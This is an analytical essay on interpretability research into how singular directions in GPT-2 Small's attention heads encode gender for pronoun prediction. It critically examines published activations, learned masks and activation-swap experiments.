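Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a direction often cover different aspects of one broad subject and are sometimes opposites. In head 3 of layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, fire and ice appeared as opposites. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the "fire" direction made that word much less likely, while deleting an "ice" direction made it more likely. They cautioned that deleting a direction from one head was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour. One commenter suspected that the distinction between positive and negative ends was misleading and suggested decompositions that allow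 only positive numbers.

Ahmad and colleagues' table gives only the top end of each list, and a few masculine words there don't show whether "she" is at the opposite end. If a direction scores "he" at 0.30 and "she" at −0.30, each unit that the head writes along it changes the logit difference by 0.60. If it scores "she" at 0.28 instead, the change is only 0.02, and the direction favours pronouns in general.

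Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, warned that arbitrary signs can affect the conclusions people draw from an SVD, and proposed a way to choose them. A consistent choice would make word lists easier to compare, but researchers would still need to read both ends of each singular vector, because the activation can be positive on one prompt and negative on another. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends as separate features and interprets each one, which seems safest.

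*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much of each word's unembedding vector lies in the 64-dimensional space that a head can write to, and lists the words with the largest share. This is a good way to find which words a head can affect. But the measure is a length, which is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a head that raises "she" from one that lowers it. It also doesn't separate the directions within the head. The sign is most of what we want to know for gender, so the method could help us choose which heads to examine but couldn't replace reading their directions.

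### What a direction could write, and when it does

A word list shows what a direction can write, but not when the head uses it. For example, the top words of L11.H7.SV0 are all feminine, and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other direction in the table. Ranking gendered directions by their weights would therefore put it first. But Ahmad and colleagues found that its activation is nearly the same on masculine and feminine prompts, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart.

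The weights do give some information about the input side. Molina compares a singular direction to an entry in a lookup table, with the reading direction as the key and the writing direction as the value, and interprets both. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a way to connect what a head reads to what it writes without an SVD. It multiplies the embedding matrix, which holds the model's initial vector for each token, by the OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The result is the table of about 2.5 billion entries that Elhage and colleagues described, with a score for every pair of attended and promoted words. We could use it to check whether attending to "Mary" promotes "she" and attending to "David" promotes "he".

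A head's input is rarely a token's initial vector. By the time L10.H9 attends to a name, ten layers have already changed the vector at that position. Some researchers pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP before building the table, but this accounts for only one of these changes. The weights therefore show the input side most clearly in early heads and the output side most clearly in late ones. The late heads in Ahmad and colleagues' table have clear lists of output words, but we can't trust a similar list of the words that trigger them.

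Running the model is a more reliable way to study the input side. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) did this for heads that specialize in particular topics. It compared when the heads were active with the words their writing directions favour, and found the two consistent. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) also starts from the SVD of the weights, but for MLPs. It treats each singular direction as a detector joined to an effector, then measures how much each pair directly contributes to the model's predictions.

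### Early heads

Token projections are less informative for early heads because later layers can change what those heads write. Only one MLP and the final layer normalisation come after a head in layer 11. L6.H3.SV30 has five layers after it, so its plural word list is a weaker guide to its effect on the prediction.

Early heads are also harder to interpret. Millidge and Black found that most directions in GPT-2 Medium were uninterpretable around layer 5, although a few were as clear as any in later layers. Molina found almost nothing interpretable in layers 0 and 5 of GPT-2 Small.

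Early heads may still carry gender information that their word lists don't show. An early head could write a signal that doesn't resemble the unembedding vector of "she", and a later layer could turn that signal into a preference for "she". The word list for the early head's direction would look like noise. The strongest heads in Vig and colleagues' experiments were in layers 4 and 5, where this method is weak, so failing to find gendered lists there wouldn't contradict their results.

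### Patterns in short lists

People are good at finding themes in short lists of words, and GPT-2 Small has 18,720 such lists if we count both ends of every direction, so some would probably look meaningful by chance.

I don't think this explains the pronoun lists. If 20 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens are feminine pronouns, the probability that five tokens drawn at random would all be feminine pronouns is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The real probability is higher, because "her" and "she" probably have similar unembedding vectors and tend to rise together, but Millidge and Black's random matrices produced no coherent lists of any kind. The connection between "her, she, She, herself, hers" is also obvious, whereas a label like "literate culture" is much more open to interpretation.

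The label may still be too broad or too narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues give excerpts of only four or five words, and the rest of the list could change how we describe a direction. One way to test a label is to check whether it predicts which passages activate the feature. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* ran each feature over 5 million tokens and had a language model write an explanation from the 16 passages that activated it most. The paper then scored the explanation on 28 passages: 8 that activated the feature and 20 random ones that didn't.

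A test like this could show whether L10.H9.SV0 responds to women in general or only to some ways of mentioning them. On the output side, the full token projection would show whether the direction also favours "woman", "actress" and "Mary", or only pronouns. The five words in the table fit either possibility.

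## How activations differ between masculine and feminine prompts

A singular direction can help GPT-2 Small choose between "he" and "she" only if its activation depends on the cue, because the activation is the only part of its output that varies with the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues averaged the activation of each of the eight directions in their table at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. They did this separately for tag-question prompts that call for "he" and those that call for "she". They report the values after ± as standard deviations.

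| Type | Direction | Masculine prompts | Feminine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | L9.H7.SV1 | +0.115 ± 0.027 | −0.453 ± 0.032 |
| Masculine | L11.H8.SV6 | +0.134 ± 0.030 | −0.412 ± 0.029 |
| Feminine | L10.H9.SV0 | −0.273 ± 0.041 | +0.652 ± 0.038 |
| Feminine | L10.H9.SV1 | −0.241 ± 0.035 | +0.512 ± 0.036 |
| Feminine | L11.H7.SV0 | +0.755 ± 0.020 | +0.774 ± 0.018 |
| Plural | L9.H7.SV0 | −0.334 ± 0.028 | −0.174 ± 0.031 |
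| Plural | L6.H3.SV30 | −0.196 ± 0.022 | −0.114 ± 0.025 |
| Plural | L11.H8.SV23 | −0.278 ± 0.024 | −0.143 ± 0.027 |

In four of the directions, the average activation has opposite signs after feminine and masculine names. L10.H9 adds a multiple of its SV0 writing direction after a name like Mary, which raises the scores of "her" and "she", and subtracts a smaller multiple after a name like David. L9.H7.SV1 has the opposite pattern, and its top tokens are "his" and "he".

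In all four cases the activations agree with the word lists. The SVD doesn't guarantee this, because the lists come from the writing directions, the activations come from the reading directions, and the decomposition uses no information about gender. The software's arbitrary choice of signs can't produce the agreement either, since flipping a direction's signs reverses both its word list and its activation.

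### The plot and the claim of linear separability

Ahmad and colleagues also plot each direction as a point, with its average activation on masculine prompts on the horizontal axis and its average activation on feminine prompts on the vertical axis. A dashed diagonal marks equal activations. The two directions of L10.H9 are far above the diagonal, at the upper left, and the two masculine directions are far below it, at the lower right. L11.H7.SV0 is almost on the diagonal. The plural directions are at the lower left, slightly above the diagonal.

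The paper describes the activations for masculine and feminine prompts as "linearly separable clusters", meaning that a flat boundary can divide the two groups without error. Separability would mean little in the full residual stream, because almost any 300 points in a 768-dimensional space are linearly separable, however we label them. With a single activation, the boundary is a cut-off on one number, so the test is much stricter.

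For L10.H9.SV0, the cut-off halfway between the two averages is 0.19, more than 11 standard deviations from either. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1/k² of the values can be more than k standard deviations from the average. Ahmad and colleagues used 150 masculine and 156 feminine prompts in their intervention experiments, so at most one prompt of each kind could be on the wrong side of the cut-off.

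The model's predictions vary much more than the four activations do. The logit difference in favour of the correct pronoun averages 2.53 on masculine prompts (standard deviation 1.48) and 2.84 on feminine prompts (standard deviation 2.12). The two kinds of prompt are therefore about 3 standard deviations apart in the model's preference for one pronoun over the other, but 18 to 23 standard deviations apart in the four activations. Other heads and MLPs might add the extra variation.

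The small deviations in the table may actually be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and would be about 12 times smaller than standard deviations for 150 prompts. The gaps would then be only 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, and the clusters would overlap. One piece of evidence for this is that the spread of the logit differences fell by roughly half when Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations with fixed averages, which is hard to explain if the activations barely varied. A plot of individual prompts would show which they are, but the averages and most of what follows don't depend on the answer.

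### How much each direction changes the head's output

Writing directions have length one, so the size of the change a direction makes to the residual stream is its singular value times the difference between the two averages. For L10.H9.SV0, this is 9.15 × (0.652 − (−0.273)), or about 8.5.

Dividing the difference by the standard deviation measures how reliably the activation distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's table, using the root mean square of the two reported deviations as the standard deviation.

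| Direction | Singular value | Difference in activation | Size of change | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10.H9.SV0 | 9.15 | 0.925 | 8.5 | 23.4 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | 7.87 | 0.753 | 5.9 | 21.2 |
| L9.H7.SV1 | 8.87 | 0.568 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| L11.H8.SV6 | 6.52 | 0.546 | 3.6 | 18.5 |
| L9.H7.SV0 | 9.23 | 0.160 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| L11.H8.SV23 | 4.32 | 0.135 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| L11.H7.SV0 | 22.07 | 0.019 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
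| L6.H3.SV30 | 4.64 | 0.082 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two directions, but the gaps between directions are quite different. L10.H9.SV0 changes the residual stream 2.4 times as much as L11.H8.SV6 does, but separates the prompts only about 1.3 times as well. The two writing directions of L10.H9 are perpendicular, so their changes combine by Pythagoras's theorem into a total of about 10.3 for that head.

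These sizes can't be converted to logits without the scores of "he" and "she" in each token projection, and Ahmad and colleagues list only the top words.

### A feminine direction that ignores the cue

L11.H7 writes 22.07 × 0.755, or 16.7 units, along SV0 on masculine prompts and 17.1 on feminine prompts, compared with 6.0 units for L10.H9.SV0 on feminine prompts. L11.H7.SV0 therefore promotes feminine words strongly, but by almost exactly the same amount after David as after Mary, so it doesn't help the model choose between the pronouns. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained give it almost no weight.

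The difference of 0.019 is very small, but it may still be real. If the reported standard deviations are right, it is nearly nine times its standard error, which would mean the head responds to something about the name.

Ahmad and colleagues describe L11.H7.SV0 as "essentially encoding variance but no discriminative signal". The claim about variance is doubtful, because this direction has the smallest standard deviations in the table. Its large singular value reflects how strongly the matrix amplifies any input along the reading direction, not how much that input varies from prompt to prompt.

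Patching L11.H7's output from a David prompt into a Mary prompt would barely change SV0, correctly suggesting that this direction doesn't carry the gender cue. Setting the head's output to zero could mislead a researcher who tested only feminine prompts. It would remove about 17 units of push towards feminine words, which would lower the model's preference for "she" if "she" scores higher than "he" in this direction. The researcher might then conclude that the direction carries the cue. The same ablation on masculine prompts would expose the mistake, because it would raise the model's preference for "he" by a similar amount.

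### The plural directions

The three plural directions separate the prompts less well than the four main gendered ones and change the residual stream much less. The plural directions lower the scores of plural words 1.7 to 1.9 times as much on masculine prompts as on feminine ones. L9.H7.SV0, for example, writes −3.1 units after men's names and −1.6 after women's.

In L9.H7, the plural direction's activations may differ between masculine and feminine prompts partly because the SVD mixed the plural and masculine directions, which have similar singular values. Rotating the two directions by 16 degrees would move the whole difference from the plural direction to the masculine one. Mixing is a less likely explanation in L11.H8, where the singular values are further apart, at 4.32 and 6.52. The activations there do seem to depend on gender, even though the top words are all plural.

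### Whether masculine is the default

The four main gendered directions, including the two masculine ones, have activations 2.1 to 3.9 times as far from zero on feminine prompts as on masculine prompts. L9.H7.SV1 writes +1.0 units after men's names, which slightly raises "his" and "he", and −4.0 units after women's names, which lowers both words by much more.

The model may represent a person as male by default. Activations would then stay fairly close to zero after David, since his name fits the default, but not after Mary, whose name requires a change from it.

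But zero is only the point at which the head writes nothing along a direction. It need not be the activation on a prompt with no gender cue. With the contribution of the constant 1 written separately, the activation is

ν·u = u₀ + Σⱼ αⱼ(xⱼ·u′)

where u₀ is the first entry of the reading direction and u′ is the rest of it. Besides the fixed u₀, words that all the prompts share, such as "So" and "isn't", may add roughly the same amount each time. Suppose that these shared contributions add up to +0.19 for L10.H9.SV0. A man's name then moves the activation down by 0.46 and a woman's name moves it up by 0.46, so the head responds equally strongly to both. For L9.H7.SV1, a shared contribution of −0.17 would make the two responses equal, at 0.28 each.

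The averages fit either account. All four directions show the same asymmetry, but this is only weakly suggestive, because if the shared contributions were random, all four would be further from zero for the same gender one time in eight. Two of the directions are also in the same head and respond to the same attended input, so they aren't independent.

The table covers only masculine and feminine prompts. Measuring the activations on prompts without a gender cue, such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't", would test whether masculine is the default. If it is, L10.H9.SV0 should have an activation near −0.27, its masculine average. If the head responds equally to both genders, the activation should be near +0.19. Reading u₀ from the weights would also help, but it would leave out the contribution of the shared words.

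The midpoint between the average activations on masculine and feminine prompts is negative for the two masculine directions and positive for the two feminine ones. So if each direction favours the pronouns in its own list over those of the other gender, all four favour "she" when averaged over the two kinds of prompt. Yet the model's final preferences are nearly balanced, at 2.53 for "he" and 2.84 for "she", so something else in the network probably favours "he". This could be a masculine default outside these four directions, which the late heads offset by having a stronger effect after women's names than after men's.

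### Evidence from older networks

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) had already proposed a masculine default, using a method that bears on the problem of the constant. They studied an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. They used 500 sentences for each combination of masculine and feminine subject and object, such as "The father likes the woman, because". Their method divides the score of each possible next word into a part from a chosen phrase and a part from everything else. It can also isolate the contribution of the network's biases, the fixed numbers it adds whatever the input.

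Jumelet and colleagues concluded that the masculine default is built into the weights, and that the gender information in the words matters mainly for feminine phrases. They found the same pattern for number, with singular as the default. If this were also true of GPT-2, the constant term could be where the model stores the masculine default, so the two wouldn't be competing explanations. But we can't assume the result carries over, because they studied an LSTM, which has no attention heads, and looked at biases throughout the network, whereas u₀ belongs to one direction of one head.

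In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) looked at where an LSTM stores gender in its word vectors. They trained the network on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether a simple classifier could tell masculine words from feminine ones in 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter". The classifier was right about 93% of the time when given the whole vector, and about 90% of the time when given only the most informative number in it.

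That number mainly distinguished feminine words from all others, while the masculine information was spread over the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues took this as another sign that the network predicts a feminine word only after explicit evidence for it. The directions in GPT-2 Small don't show an obvious equivalent of this asymmetry. The two masculine directions separate the prompts almost as well as the two strong feminine ones, but the eight directions are a selection, and there might be a more diffuse masculine signal outside them.

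### Attention to feminine cues in translation models

A head's activation depends partly on how much it attends to the name. If L10.H9 attended more to Mary than to David, its activations could be further from zero on feminine prompts even if the two names' vectors carried equally strong gender information. Ahmad and colleagues' averages combine the effects of attention and the strength of the gender information, so it is useful to know whether other models attend more to feminine cues.

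*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) examined three models that translate English into Italian, where the word for a profession usually shows the person's gender. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", "the librarian" should become "la bibliotecaria", or "il bibliotecario" if "she" is replaced with "he". The models translated both versions correctly in only 6% to 38% of such pairs, and the researchers analyzed attention only in those correctly translated pairs.

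In two of the models, OPUS-MT and mBART, attention from the profession to "she" was concentrated in a few heads, while attention to "he" was weaker and more spread out. In the third, NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine ones. Gender and stereotype overlap in these results, because between 62% and 82% of the pairs the models got right involved a profession stereotypically associated with women. "She" therefore usually fitted the stereotype and "he" usually went against it, which Manna and colleagues give as a reason for caution.

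A follow-up, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), tested three 7-billion-parameter models that, like GPT-2, generate text one token at a time: Llama 2; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 trained further on text that included translations; and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions. The models again attended more strongly to feminine pronouns than to masculine ones. The detailed analysis covers only feminine pronouns, so it can't show how large the asymmetry was in each head.

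The follow-up also tested gender-neutral prompts, which the GPT-2 activation comparison lacks, but it measured the models' output rather than their activations. The researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and counted the genders of the professions in the Italian translations. Where their software could detect a gender, Llama 2 used the masculine form 85% of the time, TowerBase 86% and TowerInstruct 75%. Some of this clear masculine preference may be ordinary grammar, because Italian conventionally uses masculine forms when a person's gender is unknown.

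Stronger attention to the feminine cue didn't always come with more correct translations. In head 10 of layer 15, average attention to the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The share of pairs translated correctly fell slightly from 13.1% in Llama 2 to 12.3% in TowerBase, then rose to 36.7% in TowerInstruct. The 2026 paper describes its attention evidence as correlational.

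These studies make it more plausible that GPT-2 treats masculine as the default, but they can't explain the asymmetry in its activations. Explaining it would require comparing how much L9.H7, L10.H9 and L11.H8 attend to men's and women's names, and separately comparing the vectors they read from those names.

### Other kinds of text

The averages all come from tag questions about a named person. In a different sentence, a head may attend to different words, and earlier layers will have changed the vectors at those words in different ways. A cut-off of 0.19 for L10.H9.SV0 might therefore fail after "The nurse said that" or in a long passage about several people, even if it separates Mary from David perfectly in the tag questions.

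The same applies to the directions that seem irrelevant. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions their method finds depend heavily on the dataset. The top word on L11.H7.SV0's list is "herself", which never correctly completes these tag questions. The direction's activation might differ much more in sentences where the model has to choose between "herself" and "himself".

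## Which directions the task needs: evidence from learned masks

Word lists and average activations describe a direction, but they don't show whether the model needs it to choose a pronoun. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask for every singular direction in GPT-2 Small. A mask is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the direction responds to the real prompt. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam and colleagues had already trained masks for whole heads, but not for the directions inside them.

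### How the training works

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights.
2. Apply the SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to the input and output matrices of every MLP, with the biases folded in.
3. Give each singular direction a mask, m.
4. Run the model on a control prompt, which Ahmad and colleagues call the corrupted prompt, and save the input to each component.
5. Run the model on the real prompt, but feed each OV and MLP direction m times its real input plus (1 − m) times the saved input.
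6. Compare the prediction with the full model's, adjust the masks to reduce a loss, and repeat with the next batch of prompts.

A masked OV direction therefore writes

σ[m(ν·u) + (1 − m)(ν̃·u)]v

where ν is the head's attended input on the real prompt and ν̃ is its attended input on the control. This is the same as

σ(ν̃·u)v + mσ(ν·u − ν̃·u)v

The first term doesn't contain m, so the direction's output on the control prompt is always included in full. The mask only scales the difference between its outputs on the two prompts. For example, L10.H9.SV1 has a mask of 0.82, and its average activation is 0.512 after women's names and −0.241 after men's. If the real prompt uses Mary and the control uses David, these averages give a mixed activation of about 0.38.

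Bhaskar and colleagues used the same kind of mixture for the connections between components. This mixture keeps the inputs to later layers close to normal, whereas setting outputs to zero does not.

### The loss

The loss has two terms:

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ m

Here p is the full model's probability distribution over the next word, and p_M is the masked model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(p/p_M), weighted by p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly if the masked model gives a low probability to a word that is likely under the full model. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a direction can get a high mask value because it affects "they" or "it", even if it has no effect on the choice between "he" and "she".

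The second term is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the masks. Without it, training could leave every mask at 1 and reproduce the full model perfectly. Ahmad and colleagues set λ to 0.00015. If their code sums the masks as the formula does, a direction has to reduce the KL divergence by only slightly more than 0.00015 to justify a mask of 1, so a mask of 1 doesn't mean that the direction is important.

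### Why QK matrices are different

For QK matrices, Ahmad and colleagues leave out the control input, so a QK direction with a mask of zero contributes nothing to the attention scores. They give two reasons. First, an attention score compares two positions, and mixing in the control would put two different measures of similarity through a single softmax, where they would interfere. Second, the mixture could hide useful directions. If a QK direction gives similar scores on both prompts, replacing one score with the other has almost no effect, so the penalty pushes the mask to zero even if the head needs the direction.

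Suppose a QK direction makes a head attend to the name, and does so equally well for Mary and David. Swapping in the control's scores would then do no harm, but deleting the direction could stop the head from attending to the name.

The second reason also applies to OV and MLP directions, but Ahmad and colleagues accept the problem there. A zero mask therefore has two meanings in their results. It means that the model can do without a QK direction, whereas for an OV or MLP direction it means that the model can do without the *difference* in that direction between the real prompt and the control.

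### How many directions remain

Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as active if its mask is above 0.01. By this measure, training on the pronoun task masked out 96.81% of the learnable directions.

The paper gives only percentages, but we can estimate how many directions remained active. GPT-2 Small has 9,216 QK directions, 9,360 OV directions and, if its MLP matrices have full rank, 18,444 MLP directions. About 1,180 of these 37,020 directions therefore remained active. This estimate agrees with the paper's other sparsity figure, 99.51%, which also counts directions whose singular values are essentially zero.

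The paper doesn't break down the active directions by type, so we don't know how many are OV directions. The table of gendered and plural directions includes seven of them, a very small part of the directions the masks kept.

Many of the others may have little to do with gender. *Beyond Patching* looked for a group of components dedicated to pronouns in GPT-2 Small and found none among the ten most important for its three pronoun tasks. These included heads that specialize in subject–verb agreement or in comparing numbers. Ablating the agreement mechanism reduced performance on the pronoun tasks more than on agreement.

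### How well the masked model matches the full one

The masked model's accuracy was 0.75 and the full model's was 0.77, a difference well within the reported uncertainty of 0.04 on each. The two models made the same prediction on 86% of prompts (an exact match of 0.86). Masking can't have turned a right answer into a wrong one on all of the other 14%, because accuracy fell by only two points.

The KL divergence was 0.13, which is low but not negligible. For example, it would be 0.13 if the full model gave "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 10%, the masked model gave them 40% and 30%, and every other word kept its probability. "She" would still be more likely than "he" in the masked model, but by much less.

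For comparison, training masked out 95.21% of directions on a task about choosing a later year, with a KL divergence of 0.23 and an exact match of 0.33. On a task about identifying who receives an object, it masked out 91.32%, with a KL divergence of 0.21 and an exact match of 0.77.

Bhaskar and colleagues found an extremely sparse pronoun circuit that matched the full model on 64% of prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.49. They say this circuit doesn't perform well. Ahmad and colleagues' exact match of 86% is clearly better, but it is less impressive if a poor circuit can reach 64%.

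### What a mask of zero means

The masked-out OV directions stay active but take their input from the control prompt. The table uses average activations from the tag-question prompts to compare what three directions write after a woman's name when the control prompt has a man's name.

| Direction | Mask of 1 | Mask of 0 | Direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10.H9.SV0 | +6.0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| L11.H7.SV0 | +17.1 | +16.7 | 0 |
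| L6.H3.SV30 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0 |

Setting the mask of L10.H9.SV0 to zero does more damage than deleting the direction would, because the direction then lowers the scores of feminine words instead of raising them. Its learned mask is 1.00.

L11.H7.SV0 received a mask of 0.000013, despite its large singular value. Its activation barely depends on the name's gender, so its activation on the control input is a nearly perfect substitute. With a mask of zero, the direction still writes about 17 units towards feminine words.

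The direction's mask shows that it doesn't carry the difference between the prompts, but deleting the direction might still change the prediction considerably. Ahmad and colleagues write that over 95% of directions "can be pruned with minimal impact", which is misleading for OV and MLP directions if pruning means removal. The 1,180 active directions reproduce the model's behaviour only when the rest of the network supplies everything that the two prompts have in common.

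### The choice of control prompt

An OV mask measures a difference from the control, so we need to know what the control was. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as a small edit to the prompt that would change the right answer, which suggests a name of the other gender. But they don't explain how they chose the control names for the examples they added to Bhaskar and colleagues' dataset. Bhaskar and colleagues describe their controls in the same general way, but drew the replacement names at random and don't mention requiring the gender to change.

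If the control names were drawn without regard to gender, about half would have had the same gender as the original name. The full model would usually predict the same pronoun for both names, so a model with every mask at zero would often give the right answer. Some of the 86% exact match would then occur without any active directions. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how well the model does with every mask at zero, so it is unclear how much of the match the active directions account for.

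This probably has little effect on the masks for the strongest gendered directions. Each direction has one mask for all prompts, and the pairs with different genders would still favor keeping L10.H9.SV0 during training.

A neutral control, such as the "That person" sentences in *APP*, could change the learned masks more. If L11.H7.SV0 responds strongly to any first name and weakly to "that person", its activation would differ between the two prompts, and training might keep the direction. The same direction could then have a mask near zero in one experiment and near one in another, with no change in the model.

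### Do masks follow discriminating power?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that training keeps directions that have a large singular value and distinguish masculine from feminine prompts, and suppresses those that don't distinguish them. L11.H7.SV0 and the four main gendered directions fit this account well. L6.H3.SV30, a plural direction, is harder to explain. Its mask is 1.00, although its singular value is only 4.64 and its contribution to the residual stream at the last token differs by about 0.4 units between masculine and feminine prompts, no more than that of L11.H7.SV0.

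L6.H3.SV30 separates the prompts more reliably than L11.H7.SV0, by 3.5 standard deviations compared with 1.0. But the loss doesn't measure separation in standard deviations, and a wide spread in a direction's activations should by itself make masking it raise the loss more, because the control prompt's activation is then often a poor substitute for the real prompt's. If activations on the real and control prompts vary independently, masking L11.H7.SV0 changes the residual stream by about 0.7 units on a typical pair of prompts, while masking L6.H3.SV30 changes it by about 0.4.

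Reliable separation could still matter because training applies masks to thousands of directions at once. If many of them shift the model slightly towards the wrong pronoun on every prompt, these errors add up, whereas errors that vary from name to name partly cancel out. Keeping a direction with a small but consistent effect would then help more than keeping one with a larger but erratic effect. This explanation is much weaker if the reported deviations are standard errors, because L6.H3.SV30 would then separate the prompts by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

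The two heads' positions in the network seem to explain this better. The reported activations are from the last token, but a mask applies at every token. L11.H7 is in the final layer, so what it writes at earlier tokens can't affect the predicted pronoun. L6.H3 has five layers after it, and their heads can move what it writes at the name or the words after it to the last token. The activation along its plural direction might differ much more between Mary and David at those earlier tokens. Later layers could also amplify the small difference at the last token. If the agreement mechanism in *Beyond Patching* also helps with pronouns, a plural direction could plausibly be part of it.

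We could test these explanations by measuring the activation of L6.H3.SV30 at every token, and by setting only its mask to zero and measuring how much the KL divergence rises. The rise might be tiny, because even a small contribution is enough to keep a direction's mask above zero.

Even among the directions that training kept, those with greater discriminating power don't always have higher masks. L10.H9.SV1 has the second-largest change in the table, at 5.9 units, but its mask is 0.82. All the directions with smaller changes have masks of 1.00, except L11.H8.SV23 (0.87) and L11.H7.SV0. L10.H9.SV1 favours nearly the same words as the stronger direction L10.H9.SV0, so the model may be able to lose part of SV1's contribution while SV0 remains fully active.

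### How far to trust the selection

Other sets of directions might work equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their search with 12 random seeds and found circuits of consistent size and quality, but two circuits typically shared only 50–70% of their combined connections. The researchers suggest that some components are vital and others redundant. Ahmad and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for directions, so we can't tell which of the 1,180 would be kept in a second run.

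The selection also depends on the penalty and the dataset. A larger λ would remove more directions, and the paper reports only one value. A direction masked to zero in the tag-question task may still matter in other kinds of text. The length of training is unclear because the paper gives 15 epochs in one place and a maximum of 150 in another.

The masks can only turn fixed singular directions up or down. If the gender signal combines two of them, training has to keep both, along with anything else they carry. This could explain why L9.H7.SV0, a plural direction, has a mask of 1.00. Its singular value is close to that of the masculine direction in the same head, so the SVD may have mixed the two. Ahmad and colleagues list the fixed directions as a limitation, and some later methods learn the directions instead.

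It is also unclear how much the training improves on simpler ways of choosing directions. Ahmad and colleagues state that their selection gives a much lower KL divergence than choosing directions at random or taking those with the largest singular values, but the appendix they cite for the numbers doesn't contain them. The low mask of L11.H7.SV0 shows that training does more than pick large singular values. A stronger baseline would rank directions by their singular value multiplied by the average difference in activation between the real and control prompts. This requires no training and would put L10.H9.SV0 far ahead of L11.H7.SV0.

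## What happens when the activations are swapped

If GPT-2 Small uses a direction's activation to predict "he" or "she", changing the activation should change the prediction. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of gendered directions with their usual values on prompts of the other gender. They used 150 masculine and 156 feminine tag-question prompts, and measured how much the model's preference shifted and how often its predicted pronoun changed.

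### The procedure

The algorithm treats each prompt as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer.
2. Calculate the activation, a, of each gendered direction.
3. Look up a′, the direction's average activation on prompts of the opposite gender.
4. Multiply the difference, a′ − a, by the singular value σ and by an amplification factor s, and multiply the writing direction v by the result.
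5. Add these vectors, sσ(a′ − a)v for each direction, to the saved residual stream.
6. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get new scores for every word.

If L10.H9.SV0 has the average feminine activation of 0.652 on a prompt about Mary, the head writes 6.0 units along this direction. The average masculine activation is −0.273, a difference of −0.925, and multiplying that difference by the singular value of 9.15 gives −8.5. Adding −8.5 to the original 6.0 leaves −2.5, the head's average output along this direction after a man's name. A factor of 1 therefore only replaces the feminine activation with a masculine one.

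With a factor of 20, the algorithm adds −169 units instead, which brings the total to −163, as if the activation were −17.8. The factor scales only the change, not the 6.0 units that the head originally wrote, although the paper describes this as amplifying the singular value.

Two of the four experiments swap all the gendered directions, one on masculine prompts and one on feminine prompts. The other two swap only the directions that match the prompts' gender. The paper doesn't list the directions in full, but they are probably the four with high masks and gendered words: L9.H7.SV1, L11.H8.SV6 and the two in L10.H9.

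### Flip rates and logit differences

The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the correct pronoun. The flip rate, in brackets, is the percentage of originally correct predictions that changed to the other pronoun after the swap.

| Factor | All directions, masculine prompts | All directions, feminine prompts | Masculine directions, masculine prompts | Feminine directions, feminine prompts |
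|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | +2.53 | +2.84 | +2.53 | +2.84 |
| 1 | −1.10 (83.5%) | +1.01 (4.7%) | +0.60 (8.9%) | +2.05 (2.8%) |
| 2 | −3.82 (100%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | +0.35 (12.3%) |
| 5 | −11.80 (100%) | −9.87 (100%) | −3.53 (100%) | −4.75 (99.1%) |
| 10 | −23.96 (100%) | −22.37 (100%) | −8.60 (100%) | −13.04 (100%) |
| 15 | −34.16 (100%) | −32.72 (100%) | −13.50 (100%) | −20.73 (100%) |
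| 20 | −42.31 (100%) | −40.82 (100%) | −18.15 (100%) | −27.59 (100%) |

The paper's main text says that the interventions flip pronoun predictions "with perfect accuracy", without giving a scaling factor. The full swap does so only at factors of 2 or more on masculine prompts and 5 or more on feminine ones. At natural strength, nearly all the "she" predictions stay the same. A caption in the appendix describes only near-complete reversal at higher scales.

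The flip rates also leave out prompts where the model's top prediction wasn't the right pronoun before the swap. The paper doesn't give the number of predictions behind each percentage, but the only counts that fit all the published figures are 79 masculine and 106 feminine predictions. A flip rate of 100% therefore covers only 185 of the 306 prompts.

The average logit differences of about −42 and −41 that the paper reports are for a factor of 20. A logit difference of −41 makes the wrong pronoun more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the right one. The original model favours "he" on masculine prompts by odds of about 13 to 1.

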